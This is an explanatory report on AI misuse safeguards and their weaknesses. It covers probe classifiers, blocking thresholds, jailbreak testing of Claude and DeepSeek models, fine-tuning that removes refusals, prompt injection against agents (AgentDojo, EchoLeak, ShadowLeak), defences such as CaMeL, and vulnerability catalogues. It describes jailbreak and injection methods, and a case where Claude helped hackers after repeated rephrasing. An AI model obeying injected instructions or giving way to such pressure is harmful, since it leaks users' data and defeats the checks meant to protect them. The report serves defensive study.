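Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

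Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average score of 16 neighbouring tokens, because a probe that scores each token alone would react to every alarming word. If one token scores +8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which counts as harmless. They also gave the highest-scoring passages the most weight in training. Otherwise, training would have pushed the probe to score the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmful too.

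In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted sum of their scores, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that got a version to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

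| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the final system were no better than the older pair, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through.

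Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of that drop came before the new design. Their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak that got all eight answers at the required level of detail. They found four in the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each. The prize contest for the two-stage system without a probe also ended without a winner, but experts outside the contest later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A contest without a winner therefore doesn't show that a determined specialist would fail.

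### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Suppose that a service receives 100,000 harmless requests about computer security in a day, along with 100 harmful ones. With an invented but plausible classifier, the choice might look like this:

| Block requests scoring at least | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
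|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 2,250 for each harmful request stopped. At 0.2, more than 99% of blocked requests are harmless. The second reduction is worth making only if one missed harmful request does more than 2,250 times as much damage as one mistaken block. Many people would accept that tradeoff to prevent help with an attack on a power grid, but not to prevent help with a spam email.

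Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a request for ransomware scores 0.95 when the user asks openly and 0.4 when the user disguises it. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks of Fable 5 unlock only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

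For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. "Dual use" means useful to attackers and defenders alike.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
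| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing patches | Allow |

A developer can also make mistaken blocks less disruptive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes a low blocking threshold easier to tolerate.

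At launch, Fable 5's classifiers had such a cautious threshold that they blocked nearly every biology question, including ordinary ones about health. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution in August to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

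Either a better classifier or a higher threshold would produce that result. To know which one did, we would need the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change. Anthropic reports only having checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions.

### Monitoring and account bans

Classifiers judge one conversation at a time. Offline monitoring searches stored conversations for patterns across many messages or accounts, so it can catch someone who spreads a project over dozens of chats or sends thousands of slightly different versions of one request. For example, the 660,000 queries of a Boundary Point Jailbreaking search should stand out in an account's history, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier queries can't detect the pattern.

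This layer is weak because it acts late. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a news summary, describes how hackers told Claude they were in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find security flaws. Claude refused at first, but they kept rephrasing their requests until it helped. Anthropic later investigated, banned the accounts and used the conversations as training material. By then the hackers had received some of the help they wanted, and a banned user can try to open another account.

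### Access for vetted users

A biologist and a terrorist may ask the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, but developers can check who the user is. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. A separate programme offers life scientists several Claude models with looser biology filters.

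Vetting lets a developer keep a strict threshold for the public while still giving access to people who need the model. It fails if an approved user misuses the model or someone steals an approved account. It also depends on how much the developer can find out about its users. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June, Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

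### Retraining after a report

Developers can also repair a classifier after someone reports a jailbreak. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

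The 99% figure comes from a static test of a known attack. Retraining also works only for attacks that the developer hears about. It still removes an attacker's easiest option, copying a published jailbreak.

### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists attack commercial models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected model. This fits the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies reported. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

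Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but it is less than one working day for a professional. However, the institute's testers are among the most experienced in the world, so most people with bad intentions would take longer or give up.

The comparison covers only two models, and protection varies widely between models. Davies says that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours to jailbreak those from others. Protection also varies within a single model, because companies concentrate their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. Getting a model to answer requests outside those subjects may take only about 10 minutes. A developer can therefore report strong test results for a new model while people post offensive output from it online.

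FAR.AI's leaderboard found a similar spread between companies in July 2026.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI had already tested a model at the weak end of this range. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes an attack in May on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers sent it requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked directly.

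They then tried three simple attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak that pretends to switch on a test mode for developers | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A claim that the user has special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A fake safety check, written into the start of the model's own reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The success rates were between 98% and 100% in each subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

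The first attack is the most damaging result. Someone had written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model. A developer who collected published jailbreaks and tested each new model on them would have found the problem before release.

Struppek and colleagues accessed the model through DeepSeek's official interface. On its own servers, the company could screen conversations with classifiers, prevent users from writing the start of the model's reply, and block the published jailbreak. The decision to release the weights therefore doesn't fully explain the results. However, these measures would not protect copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

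### Why safeguards on downloaded models come off

Most of the layers described here are outside the model. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer, the developer has no classifier screening the conversation, no record of it and no account to ban. That person can also choose whether to use any filters published with the weights.

Refusal training is the only protection that stays with a model's weights when they are shared, and more training can undo it. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights until refusals become the likely response to harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can reverse this. If the examples show a model answering harmful requests, the fine-tuned model becomes less likely to refuse but largely keeps its other abilities. The user then does not need to search for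 a jailbreak each time.

FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (February 2025) tested this on an open-weight DeepSeek model and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune through the companies' own services, and found all of them vulnerable. Earlier experiments by the same group had found that larger and more capable models could be even easier to corrupt in this way. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it, but it can do none of this when people download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

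The UK AI Security Institute's report cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, strong classifiers on a closed model delay general access to a dangerous ability by less than a year, unless open-model developers find protections that survive fine-tuning or withhold the weights.

### Holding a model back

Developers of closed models can also delay a release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

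A classifier can be good enough for one model and not for the next, as the threshold example shows. Suppose the classifier still misses five harmful requests in a hundred. If the new model can give an attacker much more useful help, those five do more damage than before. The developer can improve the classifier, delay the model's release, or lower the threshold, which would also block more harmless requests.

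Separately from the pause on releases, Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for such measures on the grounds that the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

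## Can AI agents be protected from instructions hidden in what they read?

Safety classifiers, account bans and vetting mainly target users who want to do harm. In a prompt injection, the user means no harm, and the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in text that the user's AI agent reads. An agent is a language model that can operate tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, by itself.

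### How an injection works

Suppose Priya asks her mail assistant to summarise today's messages. One is a garden centre's newsletter, in which the owner has included a line asking any AI assistant to add the tulip sale to the reader's calendar.

1. The assistant's software gives the model Priya's request and a list of tools, including one for reading mail and one for adding calendar entries.
2. The model responds with a call to the mail tool.
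3. The software runs the call and pastes the messages into the model's input, after Priya's request.
4. The model processes all this text and chooses the next step. If it treats the newsletter's line as part of its job, it calls the calendar tool.
5. The software adds the entry, because the model acts with Priya's permissions.
6. The model writes the summary, which may not mention the new entry.

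A tulip sale is harmless, but the same steps would work if a hidden line told the agent to forward a month of internal messages to a stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses that example and points out that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. NIST calls this kind of attack *agent hijacking*.

### Why the cure for database injection doesn't work

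Websites used to have a similar problem. A shop's program might build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor typed into "find the orders of customer ___". A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by a command could get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the command with an empty slot, and the database parses the command before the visitor's text goes into the slot, so nothing in the text can become a command.

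A language model receives its instructions and any outside text as a single sequence of tokens, and everything in the sequence can affect what it writes next. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this is learned behavior that no other software enforces. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models lack "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data".

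A strict boundary would also interfere with some ordinary work. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but people ask agents to follow the installation steps in a manual or do the tasks on a colleague's list. The agent then has to decide which instructions in the text the user would want it to follow.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 of the 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later version with over 900 cases.

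Ordinary program code checks the result, for example by looking at whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three numbers:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
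- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Readers can use the first two numbers to identify an agent that is safe only because it does nothing. In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the completion rate of most models fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

The attacker's knowledge also mattered. An injection that addressed GPT-4o and its user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases, only slightly more than one that used no names. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. An attacker who sends the same email to many people is therefore better off leaving names out.

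### How often do injections work now?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Unlike AgentDojo, the contest tested whether the user would notice the attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it.

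The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were the most likely to work on other models. These 44 attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

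Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. But a better attacker can succeed more often with the same information. In OpenAI's copy of the contest, Wallace and colleagues' automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has repeated it several times in 2026 and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. These are the results that Anthropic published in September, as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

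| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Such scores depend heavily on which attacks are in the set. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quoted a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic also ran the later test with its misuse classifiers on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

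OpenAI uses its own test, in which GPT-Red writes the injections. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also used a GPT-Red attacker to train Astra, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers with a different style. TechRepublic cautions in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

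All these tests put models in simulated settings. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer public contest pays for injections that work against complete commercial agents. Reflection, which published the report, is one of the contest's sponsors.

### Half the time in ten attempts?

In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' results for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It draws on a spring 2025 contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025).

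That finding no longer holds for the best models when they face attacks collected in such contests. Fable 5.1 failed in 0.7% of cases within ten attempts and Opus 5 in 3.6%. The finding is still roughly true for many other companies' models, though the two tests used different attacks and scenarios.

An attacker who can practise does much better. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, and trained a stronger version on 40 coding scenarios. The stronger version then made 200 attempts in each of those scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes that check tool results for injections.

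| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios beaten, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

If each attempt on Fable 5.1 independently had a 12.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 75% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower because the scenarios differ in difficulty. "About half" is still a fair description of what a well-prepared attacker can do to a coding agent. Anthropic considers the test far more permissive than real conditions because real attackers can't train on their exact target.

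One of Anthropic's own safeguards made Fable 5.1's result worse. The company's cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of requests in this test to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model rather than among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks too, because the classifier may have left it requests that were easier to handle safely.

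Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing have improved more clearly. VentureBeat reported in March that, in tests of an earlier Claude model, attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts without extra safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. In September, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios, once in each.

### Choosing the tools first

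Adaptive attacks have broken most defences that rely on a model to recognise an injection, so some designers instead limit what a successful injection can do. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. Priya's assistant would pick only the mail reader, so the garden centre's line could not add a calendar entry. On GPT-4o, this defence reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%.

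This defense doesn't help if the task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. It also fails when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. And if the user gives the agent several tasks in one session, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until the tool the attack needs becomes available.

### CaMeL

CaMeL controls the agent's individual actions as well as its choice of tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

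Suppose Priya writes: "Send Sam the minutes. His address is in the meeting notes." The *planning model* sees only this request and turns it into a short program:

1. notes = read the file "meeting notes"
2. address = find Sam's email address in notes
3. minutes = read the file "minutes"
4. send minutes to address

For step 2, the interpreter passes the notes to a second, *quarantined* model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. Its answer becomes the value of "address". If the notes contain a hidden order to delete Priya's files, the order has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the planning model never receives the notes.

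But an attacker could still change Sam's address in the notes, and the program would then send the minutes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. When the program combines two values, x and y, into a new one, z, the interpreter works out the new labels:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

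The result has all the sources of both values, but only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy. An email policy might allow a file to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it, or to an address that the user typed. The address in the notes came from a file that others can edit, so the interpreter stops and asks Priya unless the address's owner already has permission to read the minutes.

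CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. It completed fewer tasks partly because its planning model can't read text from outside sources. If Priya asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's email says, the planner can't write the program because the instructions are in the email.

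The guarantee covers actions that break the policy, and leaves several attacks open:

- **False content.** Text can still mislead the quarantined model about the facts. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in the AgentDojo paper that isolation would not stop a hotel listing from getting itself recommended.
- **Side channels.** A program's behaviour can reveal private information without sending it. If a program loads a picture from a website once for every unpaid bill, the site's owner can count the bills.
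- **Bad policies and careless approval.** Someone has to write a policy for every tool. If it is too loose it lets attacks through, and if it is too strict, users see so many questions that they may approve everything.

### Limits on combinations of permissions

Most developers won't rebuild their agents around an interpreter, but they can follow a simpler rule. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into leaking data. That October, Meta published a broader version, the *Agents Rule of Two*. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the three permissions below in any one session unless a person supervises it.

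| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or communicates outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser that can't send anything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web researcher on an empty computer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payroll agent that reads only company records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that reads and answers mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under this rule, only the last agent needs a person to approve its actions. Following the rule doesn't require estimating how well the model resists injections, but the categories are harder to apply than they look. An agent that can open web pages can also send data out, by putting it in the address of a page the attacker controls. The web researcher could still post spam. Many of the most useful agents are like the last one, so they would also need a person's approval.

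Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person can't see what the agent is doing. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users usually read only an agent's final message, because the full record of its actions is too long to check.

Anthropic automates part of this supervision. In its "auto mode", probes check inputs and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. In a test of browser agents, injections succeeded in 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and in none of 1,100 attempts with them. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, so this was a static test.

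### Better training or firmer limits?

OpenAI's results are the best evidence for relying on training. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning and worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. They worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been further trained against such attackers. Wallace and colleagues found no loss of ordinary abilities. Training also leaves the agent with all its tools, and it may help against misleading hotel listings, which CaMeL can't stop.

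On this view, injections will become rare enough to treat like other online fraud, especially since real attackers get little feedback and may be caught if they keep trying.

The argument for limiting what agents can do is that a low average rate of successful attacks doesn't protect against an attacker who finds one text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues sent successful attacks to the same Claude or GPT model again, at least half worked a second time. Because thousands of people use copies of the same model, an email that hijacks one agent could hijack many of the others that read it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from influencing what they do next.

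Schneier goes further and writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", though he agrees that blocking particular kinds is getting easier. A reader replied that the research Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks, and that a future model might not have to receive instructions and data in a single stream. Neither training nor today's system designs have settled whether general prevention is possible.

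For now, the better choice depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. A failure rate of 0.2% is tolerable for an assistant that can only add calendar entries, because the user can delete them. That rate is much too high for an assistant that can empty a bank account, so CaMeL seems the better choice there, even though its task completion rate is seven percentage points lower.

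## How are known vulnerabilities and their mitigations recorded?

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and an incident is an event in which harm happened or nearly happened. Either can exist without the other. The universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in commercial models were vulnerabilities. Hackers caused an incident when they got real help from Claude by claiming to be in a bug bounty.

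People keep separate lists of vulnerabilities and incidents because the lists have different uses. Engineers need to know which weaknesses to repair, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while insurers and regulators want to know what has gone wrong in practice.

### How a software flaw gets a number

Security staff refer to flaws in ordinary software by CVE numbers, such as CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that began in 1999 and now holds 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The current procedure, which took effect on 25 August, is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A typical case goes like this:

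1. A researcher reports a flaw to the company that makes the product. Many software companies are *numbering authorities*, which may assign CVE numbers for their own products.
2. The company decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data.
3. If it does, the company assigns a number. It often keeps the number private until it has a fix.
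4. The company publishes a record that names at least one affected product, gives the type or cause of the flaw, describes it in prose and links to a public source. The record should also list the repaired versions.

If the flaw is already public and the company refuses to assign a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides instead.

A CVE number lets a supplier, a customer and a researcher be sure that they are discussing the same flaw, but it doesn't show how urgent the flaw is. The CVE Program's notes from a July forum (2026) describe CVE as a naming system, and only a small fraction of the flaws on the list need urgent action.

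### Why a jailbreak fits badly

A CVE record marks a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these statuses describes a jailbreak that still works on one request in 200 after a repair. An ordinary software flaw usually behaves the same way every time, so an engineer can confirm it with one trial and confirm the repair with another. A jailbreak may work on a third of requests and fail when someone resends the same prompt. A repair may also work only some of the time. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the new version blocked the technique over 99% of the time.

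The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, even if the models share no code or weights, because they were trained on similar text. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code get one number, and products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate ones. Separate numbers for these models would hide the fact that the same technique works on all of them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which compares systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several providers, who then have to coordinate their response.

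Finally, it is hard to decide which jailbreaks count as separate vulnerabilities. Numbering authorities count two flaws as separate if engineers can fix them independently, but a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to repair. It works because of the combined effect of billions of weights, and retraining may block one wording but not a close variation. It isn't clear whether that variation is a new vulnerability or the old one incompletely fixed. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone gave more than 100 million valid combinations, which is too many to number individually.

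The rules are open to interpretation. A numbering authority may not refuse to assign a number merely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one if it can't reach a clear decision. But bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection does not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Safety classifiers are detectors of this kind, and refusal training is arguably similar.

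In practice, companies mostly decide which vulnerabilities in their products receive CVE numbers. OpenAI is the numbering authority for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, which it handles through separate channels (OpenAI, 2025). NVIDIA argues that the numbers should go to vulnerabilities in the applications and frameworks that load a model, and rarely to those in the model itself. The working group drafting guidance on AI took a similar view, finding that most issues arise in applications (CVE Board, 2025).

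The vocabulary for causes is also unsettled. A companion list, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, sorts flaws by type and has a class for applications that build prompts without separating trusted from untrusted text. According to a note in that entry, jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different class.

A practical argument for not giving jailbreaks CVE numbers is that these numbers mainly help customers find out whether they need to install an update, and users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install. The argument is weaker for models that people download. A jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and with a shared record, the developer and anyone running the model could have checked whether the new version was vulnerable to it.

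### EchoLeak

Prompt injection fits the CVE system better when the flaw lies in a particular product. Aim Security found such a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world injection exploit against a production system that needed no click from the victim. The attack had four parts:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
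2. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions.
3. It collects data from elsewhere in the company's files and messages.
4. It encodes the data in an outgoing request that the attacker can observe.

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft repaired the service and reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

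Unlike most jailbreaks, EchoLeak affected one product with one owner, plainly breached confidentiality, and depended on a route by which data left the company. Engineers can close such a route even if the model still follows later injected instructions.

Microsoft assigned a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install, but other companies may not. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security software might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, two months after it was reported. Its policy, published that November, is generally not to reserve CVE numbers for flaws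 on its own servers. Differences in how many CVE numbers AI companies have therefore reflect their policies as much as their security.

### Four catalogues for AI

Several catalogues cover what CVE leaves out. They differ in what counts as one entry, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

**MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of attack methods. MITRE, the American non-profit that also helps to run CVE, sorts the methods by the attacker's purpose (a *tactic*) and the means of achieving it (a *technique*). For example, technique AML.T0014, "Discover AI Model Family", belongs to the tactic "Discovery". An attacker who learns which family of models a product uses can practise attacks on a similar model.

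CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics and about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council also counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025.

That release also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. But an ATLAS entry describes a technique in general, so it doesn't show how often the technique works on a particular model.

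**The OWASP list** ranks types of risk. The GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its list of common website flaws, published the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the ten entries are, in order, prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, weaknesses in the supply chain, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in how a system stores and searches embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, such as letting a mail summariser delete messages.

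This edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 is the first to compare the experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), the security executive Michael Bargury says that the ranking and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. They agreed much less on prompt injection, which came first although the data contain few cases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the list attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that few attacks become incidents because organisations already defend against them.

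That explanation may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims didn't notice. Injections that leave no sign in the agent's final message, like most of those counted as successes in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, would rarely reach an incident list.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a CVE list for AI. Its *vulnerability* entries describe weaknesses, and its *reports* document particular examples of them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerability entries on the public website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The first, AVID-2022-V001, describes gender bias in how the language model BERT fills in missing pronouns in sentences about professions. This bias involves no attacker, and a CVE numbering authority would be unlikely to call it a security flaw.

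AVID covers weaknesses that arise during development but not those that appear only once a system is in use. It has only 40 entries, so a model can't be assumed safe just because it isn't listed.

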